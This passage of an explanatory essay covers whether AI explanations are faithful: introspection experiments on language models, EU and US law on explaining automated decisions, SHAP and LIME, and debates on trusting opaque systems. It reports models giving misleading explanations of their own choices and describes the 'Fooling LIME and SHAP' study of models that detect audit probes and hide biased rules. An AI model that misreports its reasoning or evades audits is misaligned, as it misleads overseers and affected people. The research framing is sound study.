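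However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five of the models that made predictions. GPT-5.2 chose to let a car carry straight on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, explaining that it avoids intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Unless the second answer was a fluke, the principle it gave can't have been its whole reason. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations misled most often about the effects of education and occupation. Sex and race made hardly any difference to the error rate, which suggests the misleading explanations weren't mainly hiding prejudice.

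Prediction is also an imperfect test of faithfulness. Claude's false claim that it carries the 1 would let anyone predict its answers to other sums, because the schoolbook method and the model's own method usually give the same result. This may be good enough for a user who only wants to know what the model will do, but a researcher who wants to know when its arithmetic will fail needs to know about the two paths it actually uses.

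### Preferences that the researchers chose

A better test of self-knowledge uses facts about a model that the model couldn't guess. In *Self-Interpretability*, Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues created such facts by training preferences into two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. "Macbeth", for instance, chooses between flats that differ in five ways, such as size and ceiling height. They gave each character five random weights between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

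The experiment then went as follows:

1. Train the model on 50 choices by each character. The weights themselves never appear in the training examples.
2. Have the model make new choices for each character, and estimate from these the weights it is really using.
3. In separate conversations, ask the model how heavily it weighs each attribute, without letting it see its choices.
4. Train it on correct reports for half of the characters, then ask about the other half.

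The weights estimated in step 2 were close to the ones the researchers had chosen (correlations of 0.84 and 0.87), so the training had worked. The table shows how well the models' reports matched the weights they were using, before and after the extra training. The last two rows are for 100 new characters, for whom the models had learned no special preferences.

| Model and characters | Before | After |
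|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trained-in preferences | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained-in preferences | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, new characters | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini, new characters | 0.40 | 0.70 |

General knowledge can't account for the first two rows, because the original versions of the two models, which hadn't learned the preferences, produced reports with correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01. General knowledge may account for part of the last two rows, because a model could use the same common sense about what a man like Jean Valjean would eat both to choose a cereal for him and to describe how it chose.

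The researchers don't claim that the models were introspecting. Training on Macbeth's choices may have stored something like "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which the model then used both to choose and to describe the choice. The report would then be accurate without introspection. That might not matter for explanation, as long as the choice and the report have the same cause, but the experiment doesn't show that they do. It also covers only one kind of decision, and nobody has tested whether this training would improve a model's account of how it adds.

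### Injected concepts

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether a model's reports depend on its internal states. He recorded a Claude model's activations when someone asked it about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference is a direction that represents dust. He then told the model that researchers might inject a "thought", added this direction to its activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether it detected one. The instructions in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up study, tell the model that half of the trials will include an injection.

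A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected an injected concept before mentioning the concept, and then named it correctly. Otherwise, it might have inferred the injection from its own writing about dust, as an outsider could. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

A 20% success rate is low, but a model that was guessing would have to pick the right word from thousands. Lindsey also tested whether injections simply made the model say yes, and found no such effect on unrelated questions whose answer was no.

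In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model replied that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. The concept had plainly affected its answer, but the model denied this, much as the shoppers denied that position had affected theirs. The model also did much worse without a warning. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 injections produced a reply that suggested awareness of the concept. Even in successful trials, he could verify only that the model had detected and named the concept. Its remarks about how the thought felt may have been invented.

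Another of his experiments resembles the trick with the photographs. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model normally replied that the word was an accident. But if he injected the concept of bread into its activations at an earlier point, it replied that the word was intentional. The model was apparently checking the word against what it had represented earlier, rather than just making up an explanation. Johansson's participants mostly failed to make that check. The check can also produce a false report, since Lindsey, not the model, wrote "bread" in both cases.

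Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, which it has since replaced. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but among the other models, more capable ones didn't consistently do better. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and says failure is still the norm.

### How this compares with people

A fluent explanation is weak evidence of self-knowledge in people and models alike, because both can build one from common knowledge. The best model scores are close to the human ones. After training, GPT-4o's reports reached a correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.80 for people in Morris's first study of homes. The comparison is rough, because the people had nine attributes to describe instead of five, and nobody had trained them to describe their choices.

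It is much easier to find out when a model's explanation of its own answer is wrong than when a person's is. Researchers can ask fresh copies of a model the same question with and without a hint, but they can't have a shopper choose between the stockings again with no memory of the first choice. They can also change one of the model's internal states and see whether its report changes. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small part of a model's activity controls what it can put into words, which may explain why some reports are wrong. The paths Claude uses for addition may lie mostly outside that part.

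Researchers can also use what they find inside a model to correct its explanations of its answers. If they know the real causes of those answers, they can check and correct the model thousands of times, which psychologists could rarely do with a shopper explaining her choices. The model may learn only to repeat the correct explanations for the cases it trained on, so researchers have to test it on different ones. For example, they could train a model to describe the two paths it uses for addition, then ask how it multiplies and compare its reply with what they find inside.

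## What the law asks for when it asks for an explanation

Claude's false claim that it carried the 1 harms nobody, but a lender that gives a customer a false explanation for refusing her a loan may be breaking the law. Whether an opaque system can satisfy such laws depends on what they require, which is usually much less than a full account of how the decision was made.

### The judge's hunch and the judge's reasons

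Courts and public agencies have to give reasons for many of their decisions. In *The Judgment Intuitive*, Hutcheson (1929), a federal trial judge in Texas, described how he reached a decision before writing down his reasons. He decided easy cases more or less by rule of thumb. In hard ones he went through all the evidence and arguments, then brooded and waited for a hunch. He looked for legal categories to support the result only after the hunch came. He agreed with another legal writer, whom he took to be saying that "the judge really decides by feeling, and not by judgment", and that the reasoning appears only in the written opinion.

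Hutcheson tested these hunches. In ship-collision cases, where each crew swore to its own side's story, he replayed the accident in his mind with every witness where they claimed to have been. When a hunch came, he rearranged the scene to fit it and checked whether the story now worked, much as the fire commander tried out the rescue harness in his imagination. *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition* (Ralli, 2025) likewise treats a judge's intuition as a skill.

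One judge's report about his own mind is weak evidence, but a study published in 2007 gives it some support. Chris Guthrie and colleagues gave 252 Florida trial judges a three-question test that includes the bat-and-ball puzzle, and the judges got an average of 1.23 questions right. They evidently often went with their first answer, though they may reason differently in a trial.

If Hutcheson is right, a judge's opinion justifies the ruling but may be a poor explanation of what caused it. American courts mostly accept this. In 1941 the Supreme Court said that judges should not probe the mental processes behind a cabinet secretary's decision. An appeal court decides whether the law and the evidence support a ruling. Hutcheson knew judges whose rulings were upheld on appeal, but hardly ever for the reasons they had given.

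The duty to give reasons still restrains a judge. Hutcheson says a judge "must at least appear reasonable" and feels uncomfortable if no legal category will support his view. Someone who has to publish reasons can't easily act on a hunch they can't justify. The reasons must also be genuine. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's decision to add a citizenship question to the census because the official reason seemed contrived. So courts sometimes ask what actually motivated an official, but usually only when there are signs that the stated reason isn't the real one.

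### What a company must tell someone its computer turned down

European law asks for more when a computer decides. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, works like this:

1. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them about as seriously.
2. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract makes necessary, that a law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented.
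3. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still have a human step in, give their own point of view and contest the decision.
4. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Legal scholars argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in the regulation's introductory recitals, which aren't binding. An Austrian case settled the question. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. But the score the agency sent her showed very good credit, and the agency told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting".

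The Court of Justice of the EU, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It had already held in 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it, which is why the duty can fall on a credit agency. The judgment also says how plain the explanation has to be:

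- A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining.
- The Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the woman how far different data about her would have led to a different result.
- If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. Austria can't settle the matter in advance with a general rule in the company's favour.

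An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the agency to disclose far more: her data, the formula, the value assigned to each of her details, and a list of scores from the surrounding year so she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice put less weight on completeness because it thought the explanation was mainly meant to let her contest the decision. To do that, she has to understand the reasons well enough to spot a mistake or object to a criterion.

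The words "actually applied" matter most here because they rule out a justification composed afterwards, however good. The agency's explanation therefore has to be faithful in a way that Hutcheson's did not, but it doesn't have to be complete. Rao, and separately Suzuki and Wang, proved limits on explanations that reproduce everything a model does, or its exact probabilities, but an explanation that long would fail the Court's test anyway.

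### When a person makes the final decision

If a bank employee genuinely assesses an application and uses a score only as a guide, the decision isn't "solely" automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these cases. According to RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, a person can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system of a kind listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes most credit scoring. It must also affect the person significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

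Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that this may limit Article 86's practical impact. That is probably right for fully automated refusals, where the GDPR already applies, but less so for the many decisions in which an employee makes the final choice.

Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, has formally applied since 2 August 2026, although it is hard to say when it starts to matter. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed most rules for high-risk systems in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. But the postponed rules are all in Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, according to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk in *Article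 86*. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended list of dates, has no exception for Article 86.

A bank could still resist a request. The test for whether a system counts as high-risk is in the postponed chapter, so the bank might argue that until December 2027 it has no "high-risk AI system" to explain. A customer could reply that the legislators didn't change Article 86's date and that Annex III already names credit scoring. The bank has a stronger argument if its system is on the market before the postponed rules begin. The amended Act then applies to whoever operates the system only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption doesn't cover the Act's list of banned practices, but it isn't otherwise limited to particular articles. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) Until a court rules, many customers may have a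 right that they can't enforce.

The GDPR may change too. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced the member states' position on a separate proposal to simplify it (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

### The American credit notice

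American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns someone down must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The official commentary on the rule says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored.

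This rule also requires causes, but in little detail. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason, for example, without adding "too short". In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the rule, said that lenders can't use the complexity of their algorithms as an excuse for not giving reasons. An agency can withdraw such guidance, but the Act itself requires lenders to give reasons.

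Some states have added their own rights. Under a Minnesota law that took effect on 31 July 2025, people can ask why automated profiling led to a significant decision about them and, if feasible, what they could have done to get a different one. The law exempts banks, so it offers little help to most people who are denied loans.

### One refused loan

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula and accepts anyone who gets at least 55 points:

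S = 20 + 8I + 3Y − 12M

I is monthly income in thousands of dollars, Y is years in the current job and M is the number of missed payments in the past two years. An applicant earns $4,000 a month, has been in her job for two years and has missed one payment. Her score is 20 + 32 + 6 − 12 = 46, so the lender refuses her. When she asks why, the lender could give her three different answers, all true.

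The lender can explain *how it computed the score* by showing her the formula and the sum. She can check the arithmetic and the data, but this answer would be useless to her if the formula had a thousand factors instead of three.

*The main reasons.* Her points don't reveal these by themselves. Income contributed most to her score, but 32 points could be a lot or a little. The lender has to compare her with someone, and the commentary on Regulation B accepts at least two ways of doing so. One uses the average applicant who only just passed, and the other uses the average of all applicants. Suppose the averages are as follows:

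| Factor | Her points | Applicants who just passed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 32 | 24 | 44 |
| Years in job | 6 | 15 | 12 |
| Missed payments | −12 | −4 | −3 |
| Total, including the fixed 20 | 46 | 55 | 73 |

Compared with people who just passed, she lost 9 points for her short time in the job and 8 for the missed payment, while her income helped her. Compared with all applicants, she lost 12 points for income, 9 for the missed payment and 6 for time in the job. Neither comparison misrepresents the formula, but a letter based on the first would list her new job as the main problem, and a letter based on the second would list her low pay.

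An explanation can give the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. She was 9 points short. She would have passed with five years in the job instead of two, with an income of $5,125, or with no missed payment.

The second answer is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the output compared with some starting point. The third is a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the input would have had to differ to change the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed explaining automated decisions this way. They argued that counterfactuals can help someone understand, contest or change a result without knowing how the system works inside.

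To find the smallest change, the lender has to compare years with dollars. A common solution is to divide each change by how much applicants typically differ on that factor. If they differ by $1,500 in income, five years in the job and one missed payment, the three changes are 0.75, 0.6 and 1, so the lender should tell her about her time in the job. If they differ by only three years in the job, that change becomes 1, and the lender should tell her about her income instead.

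The counterfactual can also be poor advice, because it changes one factor and holds the others fixed, whereas in life the others change too. Suppose she missed the payment 18 months ago. Six months from now it will no longer count, and with two and a half years in the job she will score 59.5. A letter telling her to wait until she had five years in the job would be correct under the formula, but she would wait two and a half years longer than necessary.

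### How post hoc methods go wrong

The applicant's three answers were all correct because the lender could read its own formula. For an opaque model, engineers have to estimate attributions with a separate post hoc method. LIME, the method from Carlos Guestrin's group that could highlight words in an e-mail, makes many altered copies of a case, runs them through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, starts from a baseline and adds the person's features one at a time, in every possible order. It then gives each feature its average effect. With two features, the number for the first is

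φ₁ = ½[f(1) − f(0)] + ½[f(1, 2) − f(2)]

where f(0) is the baseline score, f(1) and f(2) are the scores with one feature added, and f(1, 2) is the score with both. For a plain sum like the lender's formula, SHAP with all applicants as the baseline gives her points minus the averages in the last column of the table: −12 for income, −6 for years in the job and −9 for the missed payment.

SHAP is less helpful when features interact. Suppose another lender deducts 20 points only from people who have both a new job and a missed payment. Then f(1) and f(2) equal the baseline, f(1, 2) is 20 lower, and SHAP assigns −10 to each feature. An applicant with both would gain all 20 points by fixing either one, and nothing more by fixing the other. From the SHAP values, she would reasonably expect to gain only 10 by fixing one.

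Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). For models as flexible as neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can fail to do better than random guessing at predicting how changing a feature would affect the output. The researchers also found that simply running the model again with different inputs could answer such questions better.

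*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, 2022) also reported that popular explanation methods often disagreed about which features mattered most to the same decision, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. A lender could therefore try several methods and send the customer the explanation that makes the lender look best.

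A dishonest lender could go further. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases, which often look unlike real people. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that recognised the artificial cases and ignored race and sex when judging them, but judged real people entirely by one or the other. Their data included records of German loan applicants. The explanations often ranked an irrelevant feature first instead of race or sex. A regulator who sees only the explanations can't tell whether they came from an honest lender or from one using such a model.

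### When the rule is clear but makes no sense

Suppose the lender's formula also deducted 15 points from anyone who drives an old car. The applicant could understand the rule and still want to know what her car has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary on Regulation B requires a lender to disclose the actual reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness, and gives "age of automobile" as an example.

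Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas say in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) that people often confuse two complaints about automated decisions. A model is *inscrutable* if nobody can follow how it gets from input to output, and *nonintuitive* if people can follow the rule but can't see why it should hold. Simplifying the model or adding a post hoc explanation may fix the first problem, but often it only reveals the second. In Ludwig and Mullainathan's study of faces, for example, naming the feature "heavy-faced" let people state the pattern in judges' decisions but didn't help them see why it should hold.

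Selbst and Barocas also warn against using intuition to decide which rules are acceptable. A strange factor may predict repayment well for reasons nobody has thought of, and a natural-sounding one, such as a home address, may stand in for race. They would rather have developers document why they built the model as they did, including which data they chose, what they trained it to predict and which alternatives they rejected. This resembles what Clancey wanted to add to MYCIN, where a doctor could read the rule about tetracycline but not the reason for it. Such records can't prove a rule is fair, but a court can examine them as well as the rule.

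### What an opaque system can and can't provide

A lender can tell an applicant what data its model used even if nobody can follow how the model works. It can also test any particular change by running her application again with, say, a higher income. If the same input always gives the same output, this test shows exactly how the model responds to that change, however complicated the model is. Finding the *smallest* change that would get her approved is harder, because there may be too many combinations to try, but any change that works is still useful to her. The Court of Justice said that information of this kind might be enough for a credit profile, so opacity alone doesn't make the European duty impossible to meet.

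The American duty is harder to meet. A lender can list principal reasons for any decision, but the law requires the real ones. If the model is opaque, the lender may have no way to tell which of two conflicting lists is accurate. Changing one factor at a time helps, but it can mislead when factors interact. If the lender used a language model and copied the model's own explanation into the letter, the reasons might be no more accurate than Claude's claim that it carried the 1. The safest way to comply is to use a formula that people can read, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends for all high-stakes decisions. Even then, as the refused loan shows, the lender has to choose a comparison, and it would be more honest to say which one it chose.

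Even a faithful explanation of the model cannot show the applicant whether the lender *should* refuse people for changing jobs. To justify that, the lender would need evidence that people in new jobs repay less often, and an argument that it is fair to judge her by what other people did. It would need both whether the model was a formula with three terms or a network with a billion weights.

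## Whether to trust judgments that come without reasons

The law can require lenders to give reasons, but people often act on judgments that come without any. A hatchery pays a chicken sexer who can't say what he saw in a chick, and a nurse watches a patient closely because a doctor has a bad feeling. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such judgments count as knowledge, and the same disagreement is now part of the debate about opaque machines.

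### The chicken sexer and Mr. Truetemp

Carlson could point to the cue with some help, but philosophers usually imagine a chicken sexer who sorts chicks almost perfectly and has no idea how. In some versions, he thinks he is going by sight when he is really going by smell. Philosophers ask whether he knows that the chick in his hand is male.

Reliabilists say that a belief can be justified even if the believer can't give reasons for it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that, roughly, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to describe the process or show that it works. This fits ordinary perception well, since a small child can know there is a dog in the room without knowing anything about eyesight.

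In 1990, Keith Lehrer invented Mr. Truetemp as a counterexample. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and makes him think of the right figure. He accepts these thoughts without wondering where they come from, and has never checked them against a thermometer. One day he thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows this, because Truetemp has no idea whether his thoughts about the temperature can be trusted. Internalists conclude more generally that a belief is justified only if its grounds are available to the person who holds it.

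A reliabilist can insist that Truetemp does know the temperature, and that the case seems doubtful only because it is so odd. Or she can add that knowledge requires having no good reason for doubt, a requirement Truetemp fails because anyone who suddenly starts having exact thoughts about the temperature should be suspicious. This second reply handles the case better, but in making it she concedes that the believer's own point of view matters.

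The internalist's demand is also easier to meet than it sounds, because grounds for trusting a judgment needn't include an explanation of it. Truetemp could compare his thoughts with a thermometer for a month. He would then have good grounds for trusting them without knowing how they arise. Likewise, a chick sexer whose supervisors have checked his judgments on thousands of chicks has grounds that an unchecked beginner lacks, even if both are equally accurate.

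The hatchery owner needs evidence of the sexer's record whichever theory is right, because she can't base a hiring decision on reliability she knows nothing about. Someone deciding whether to use an opaque machine needs evidence of its record for the same reason.

### Trusting a machine for its record

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, turned reliabilism into a theory of when to believe computer simulations, which they called computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied it to medicine. They imagine a program called dose-AI that calculates doses of chemotherapy. On their view, hospital staff are justified in believing its results if the program is reliable, even if nobody can follow its calculations. Four kinds of evidence, taken over from the earlier paper, can show that it is:

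- *Verification and validation.* Developers compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- *Robustness analysis.* They check that a result doesn't depend on some quirk of the model, such as a poor simplification.
- *Track record.* They look at how earlier systems of this kind succeeded or failed.
- *Expert knowledge.* Specialists assess the program and its results.

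Durán and Jongsma call a program reliable if it yields trustworthy results most of the time. This standard is far too low for chemotherapy, since a program that got 60% of doses right would meet it. Any usable version of the theory needs a standard that rises with the harm a mistake would do.

They also argue that explanation software can't solve the problem, because the software is opaque too, and we would need a further reason to believe it. This is only partly right. LIME's output is a short weighted sum that anyone can read. We don't know whether the sum matches the model, but engineers can test that on new cases.

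*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025), a later chapter, adds scientific practice and the judgment of whole research communities to the evidence for reliability. Durán calls his theory "externalist" because none of this evidence comes from inside the algorithm. But Lehrer's internalist wants grounds available to the *believer*, and a doctor who has read the test results has such grounds. So computational reliabilism, as a hospital would use it, should satisfy many internalists too.

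Durán's main example shows how hard it is to say what a machine is reliable at. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photographs. About 1,120 were of people with no criminal convictions, and the rest were of people who had convictions or were wanted for crimes. The network scored 0.954 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Durán describes this as being right about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with shuffled labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

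Durán holds that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of his face, however accurate the network is. He uses this example to argue against transparency, since a list of the facial measurements behind a verdict would give no reason to believe it. But the example is an equal problem for a reliabilist who relies on test scores. The reliabilist's best reply is that the test didn't measure whether people were criminals. Convictions depend on police and courts, who may themselves respond to faces, and the two sets of photographs may have differed in ways that have nothing to do with crime. An explanation could have helped here, for example by showing that the network's verdicts depended on people's collars.

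Overall accuracy can also mislead when one answer is rare. Suppose the network really did classify 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else correctly, and that one person in 100 is a criminal. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 95 of the 100 criminals and 495 of the 9,900 others. About five in six of the people it flagged would be innocent, even though it was right about 95% of people overall.

### What a good record leaves open

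Durán and Jongsma accept that a doctor can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it. They give the example of an algorithm that correctly finds a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could say they were putting safety first.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that it is often hard to separate facts from values in this way. Suppose an opaque program recommends a course of chemotherapy. It may have weighed a longer life against more pain in a way the patient would reject, and neither she nor her doctor can tell. Testing the program's accuracy won't reveal this, because somebody must first decide what counts as the right treatment. But the patient may not need to know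 how the program works. It might be enough to tell her what its developers trained it to achieve, and to show her the other options with their risks, which Durán and Jongsma themselves recommend.

Véliz and colleagues also point out that a reliable program can become unreliable. They imagine one that, in doubtful cases, correctly gives more serious diagnoses to patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later, the program may keep giving those patients more serious diagnoses. Surgeons would then remove tumours that would never have caused harm, and nobody would notice, because nobody can tell what a removed tumour would have done. They say only randomised trials could reveal the overtreatment. If so, this is an argument for better tests rather than for explanations, though a doctor who could see the postcode in the formula might have caught the problem sooner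 and more cheaply.

They also point out that people tend to trust automated advice too much, so a program that deserves some trust may get more than it deserves. And they note that Durán and Jongsma say computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma write that the commentators' most prominent worry was the merits of computational reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

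*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends the theory to people and machines working together. It treats complementarity, where a team does better than either the person or the machine alone, as one sign of reliability among several. For example, Ludwig and Mullainathan's network and the legal staff predicted judges' decisions better together than separately. Complementarity isn't enough on its own, because a team can do better than both of its members and still be wrong too often to trust.

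### The parity argument

If reliability is what counts, it seems unfair to ask more of machines than of people. We can set out the argument like this:

1. We rightly act on the judgments of some experts who can't explain them, because those experts are reliable.
2. Some opaque machines are at least as reliable at the same task.
3. No other difference between the expert and the machine matters here.
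4. So we should act on those machines' judgments too.

The first premise holds only for experts who have learned in a regular environment with good feedback, as Kahneman and Klein argued. The second has to be tested. Most critics attack the third.

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for holding medical AI to the same standard of explanation as the rest of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods. Doctors also make judgments about individual patients that they can't fully explain. Some treatments with plausible explanations, on the other hand, did great harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false. Another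 trial, which gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at risk of lung cancer, was stopped early because more of them were getting the disease than people taking a placebo.

London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation where medical knowledge is incomplete. He calls a general preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" when there is no evidence that patients benefit from it. He wants regulators to approve each system only for the tasks it has passed tests on, much as they approve drugs for particular conditions, and to compare it with existing care in trials before hospitals adopt it.

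London's examples show that an untested explanation is worth little, but not that an explanation adds nothing to a test. Aspirin is also an imperfect model for software because, as Véliz and colleagues note, it works the same way from year to year, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new data. London's critics also reply that a more accurate program doesn't necessarily help more patients. Suppose an opaque program detects 90 of 100 cancers but doctors act on only 70% of its warnings, so 63 patients get treatment. If a readable program detected only 85 but doctors acted on 80% of its warnings, 68 patients would get treatment. A trial of the kind London wants could measure whether doctors do respond better to readable programs.

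Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. We ask a judge or a manager for practical reasons, based on what they believed and wanted, and never for an account of what happened in their brains. On this view, explanations of the same kind should be enough for machines.

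In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill rejects the argument that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers, so it is a mistake to worry that it should be more transparent. The weak point is the step from the first claim to the second. If people and machines are equally opaque, we might conclude that both should explain themselves better or, with Dennett, that a machine which explains itself no better than we do hasn't earned our trust.

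### Machines we can take apart

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed off Indonesia in 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor reported that the nose was too high, and the flight software pushed it down. An explanation in terms of beliefs and aims would be that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "wanted" to lower it. That explanation is true but almost useless, because investigators needed to know that the design relied on a single sensor, which engineers could change.

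We can seldom explain a person's decision in terms of how the brain works, and we can't redesign the brain if we don't like the answer. We can often do both with software, and people chose its design, so Günther and Kasirzadeh think its makers owe more of an account. They add that some networks may not allow an explanation in terms of beliefs at all. A network that recognises dogs might depend on a quantity such as

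x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

where each x is the colour of a pixel. Nobody can translate this into a belief about dogs.

Their argument is strongest for the people who build and repair a system, because a patient can't do anything with a wiring diagram. The Boeing software wasn't opaque in the way a neural network is, so the crash shows that makers should examine their designs, not that they should avoid neural networks. Testing the aircraft with a broken sensor could also have revealed the danger, but only if someone had thought of that test, and reading the design could have suggested it.

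### Institutions, and reasons that bind

Jocelyn Maclure accepts that individual minds are limited, but argues that human decisions also pass through institutions. A judge, for example, has to follow rules of evidence and publish an opinion, and a higher court may overturn the ruling. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, reports Maclure's view that such checks can make up for the weaknesses of individual minds and make human decisions more transparent and reliable than a machine's.

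This is a good reply for courts, where even the rulings Hutcheson reached by hunch could be appealed. It is much weaker for a manager who rejects an application after a glance. Institutions can also check machines by auditing them, hearing complaints about them and withdrawing the ones that fail. Maclure's argument is therefore a reason to distrust a machine that has replaced a whole system of checks, but not one that works within such a system.

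Peters thinks Maclure concedes too much about individuals. Suppose a manager rejects a job applicant on a hunch and says she did it because he had never led a team. She may be wrong about why she rejected him. But after giving that reason, she will feel some pressure to apply the same standard to the next applicant, and her colleagues can complain if she doesn't. Her reason is partly a commitment, so it can become true of her later decisions even if it wasn't true of this one. Peters calls this the regulative function of reasons. By contrast, when LIME produces a reason for a network's decision, that reason has no effect on the network's later decisions.

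The researchers who switched people's photographs later found some support for this idea. People who had been given the wrong face tended to prefer that face when they chose again. But Peters's reply doesn't help the applicant whom the manager rejected before making up a reason.

The contrast with machines is also weaker for language models. A reason that a model gives becomes part of the text it processes for the rest of the conversation, so it may influence later answers. It doesn't affect the model's answers to the next user, who starts a new conversation, so the model may then contradict the principle it gave earlier, as GPT-5.2 did about swerving the car. Developers can test for this by comparing a model's explanations with its decisions in similar cases, and they could train it to be more consistent.

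People don't always live up to the reasons they give. Many radiologists rated the same images differently on different occasions, while a fixed formula gives the same answer every time without any commitment to do so. Peters claims only that human decisions are *sometimes* more transparent than an AI system's because people try to live up to their stated reasons. That seems right where a person gives reasons in public and has to face the same people again.

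### Scale, strange cases and blame

A doctor with a bad rule harms her own patients, but a program with a bad rule may harm patients in a thousand hospitals. Second opinions also stop working. Suppose three doctors each miss a certain disease 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three will miss it in one patient in 1,000. If the patient instead visits three hospitals that use the same program, and it misses the disease 10% of the time, all three will miss it in one patient in ten. (Doctors who trained together share some mistakes, so the real difference is smaller.)

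Scale does make a program easier to test and correct, since developers can run it on more cases than a doctor sees in a lifetime and fix every copy at once. But even a large number of tests can miss rare, dangerous mistakes. If a program makes no dangerous mistake in n independent test cases, we can be 95% confident only that its true rate of such mistakes is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be one in 1,000. At that rate, a program used on a million patients a year would make about 1,000 dangerous mistakes annually.

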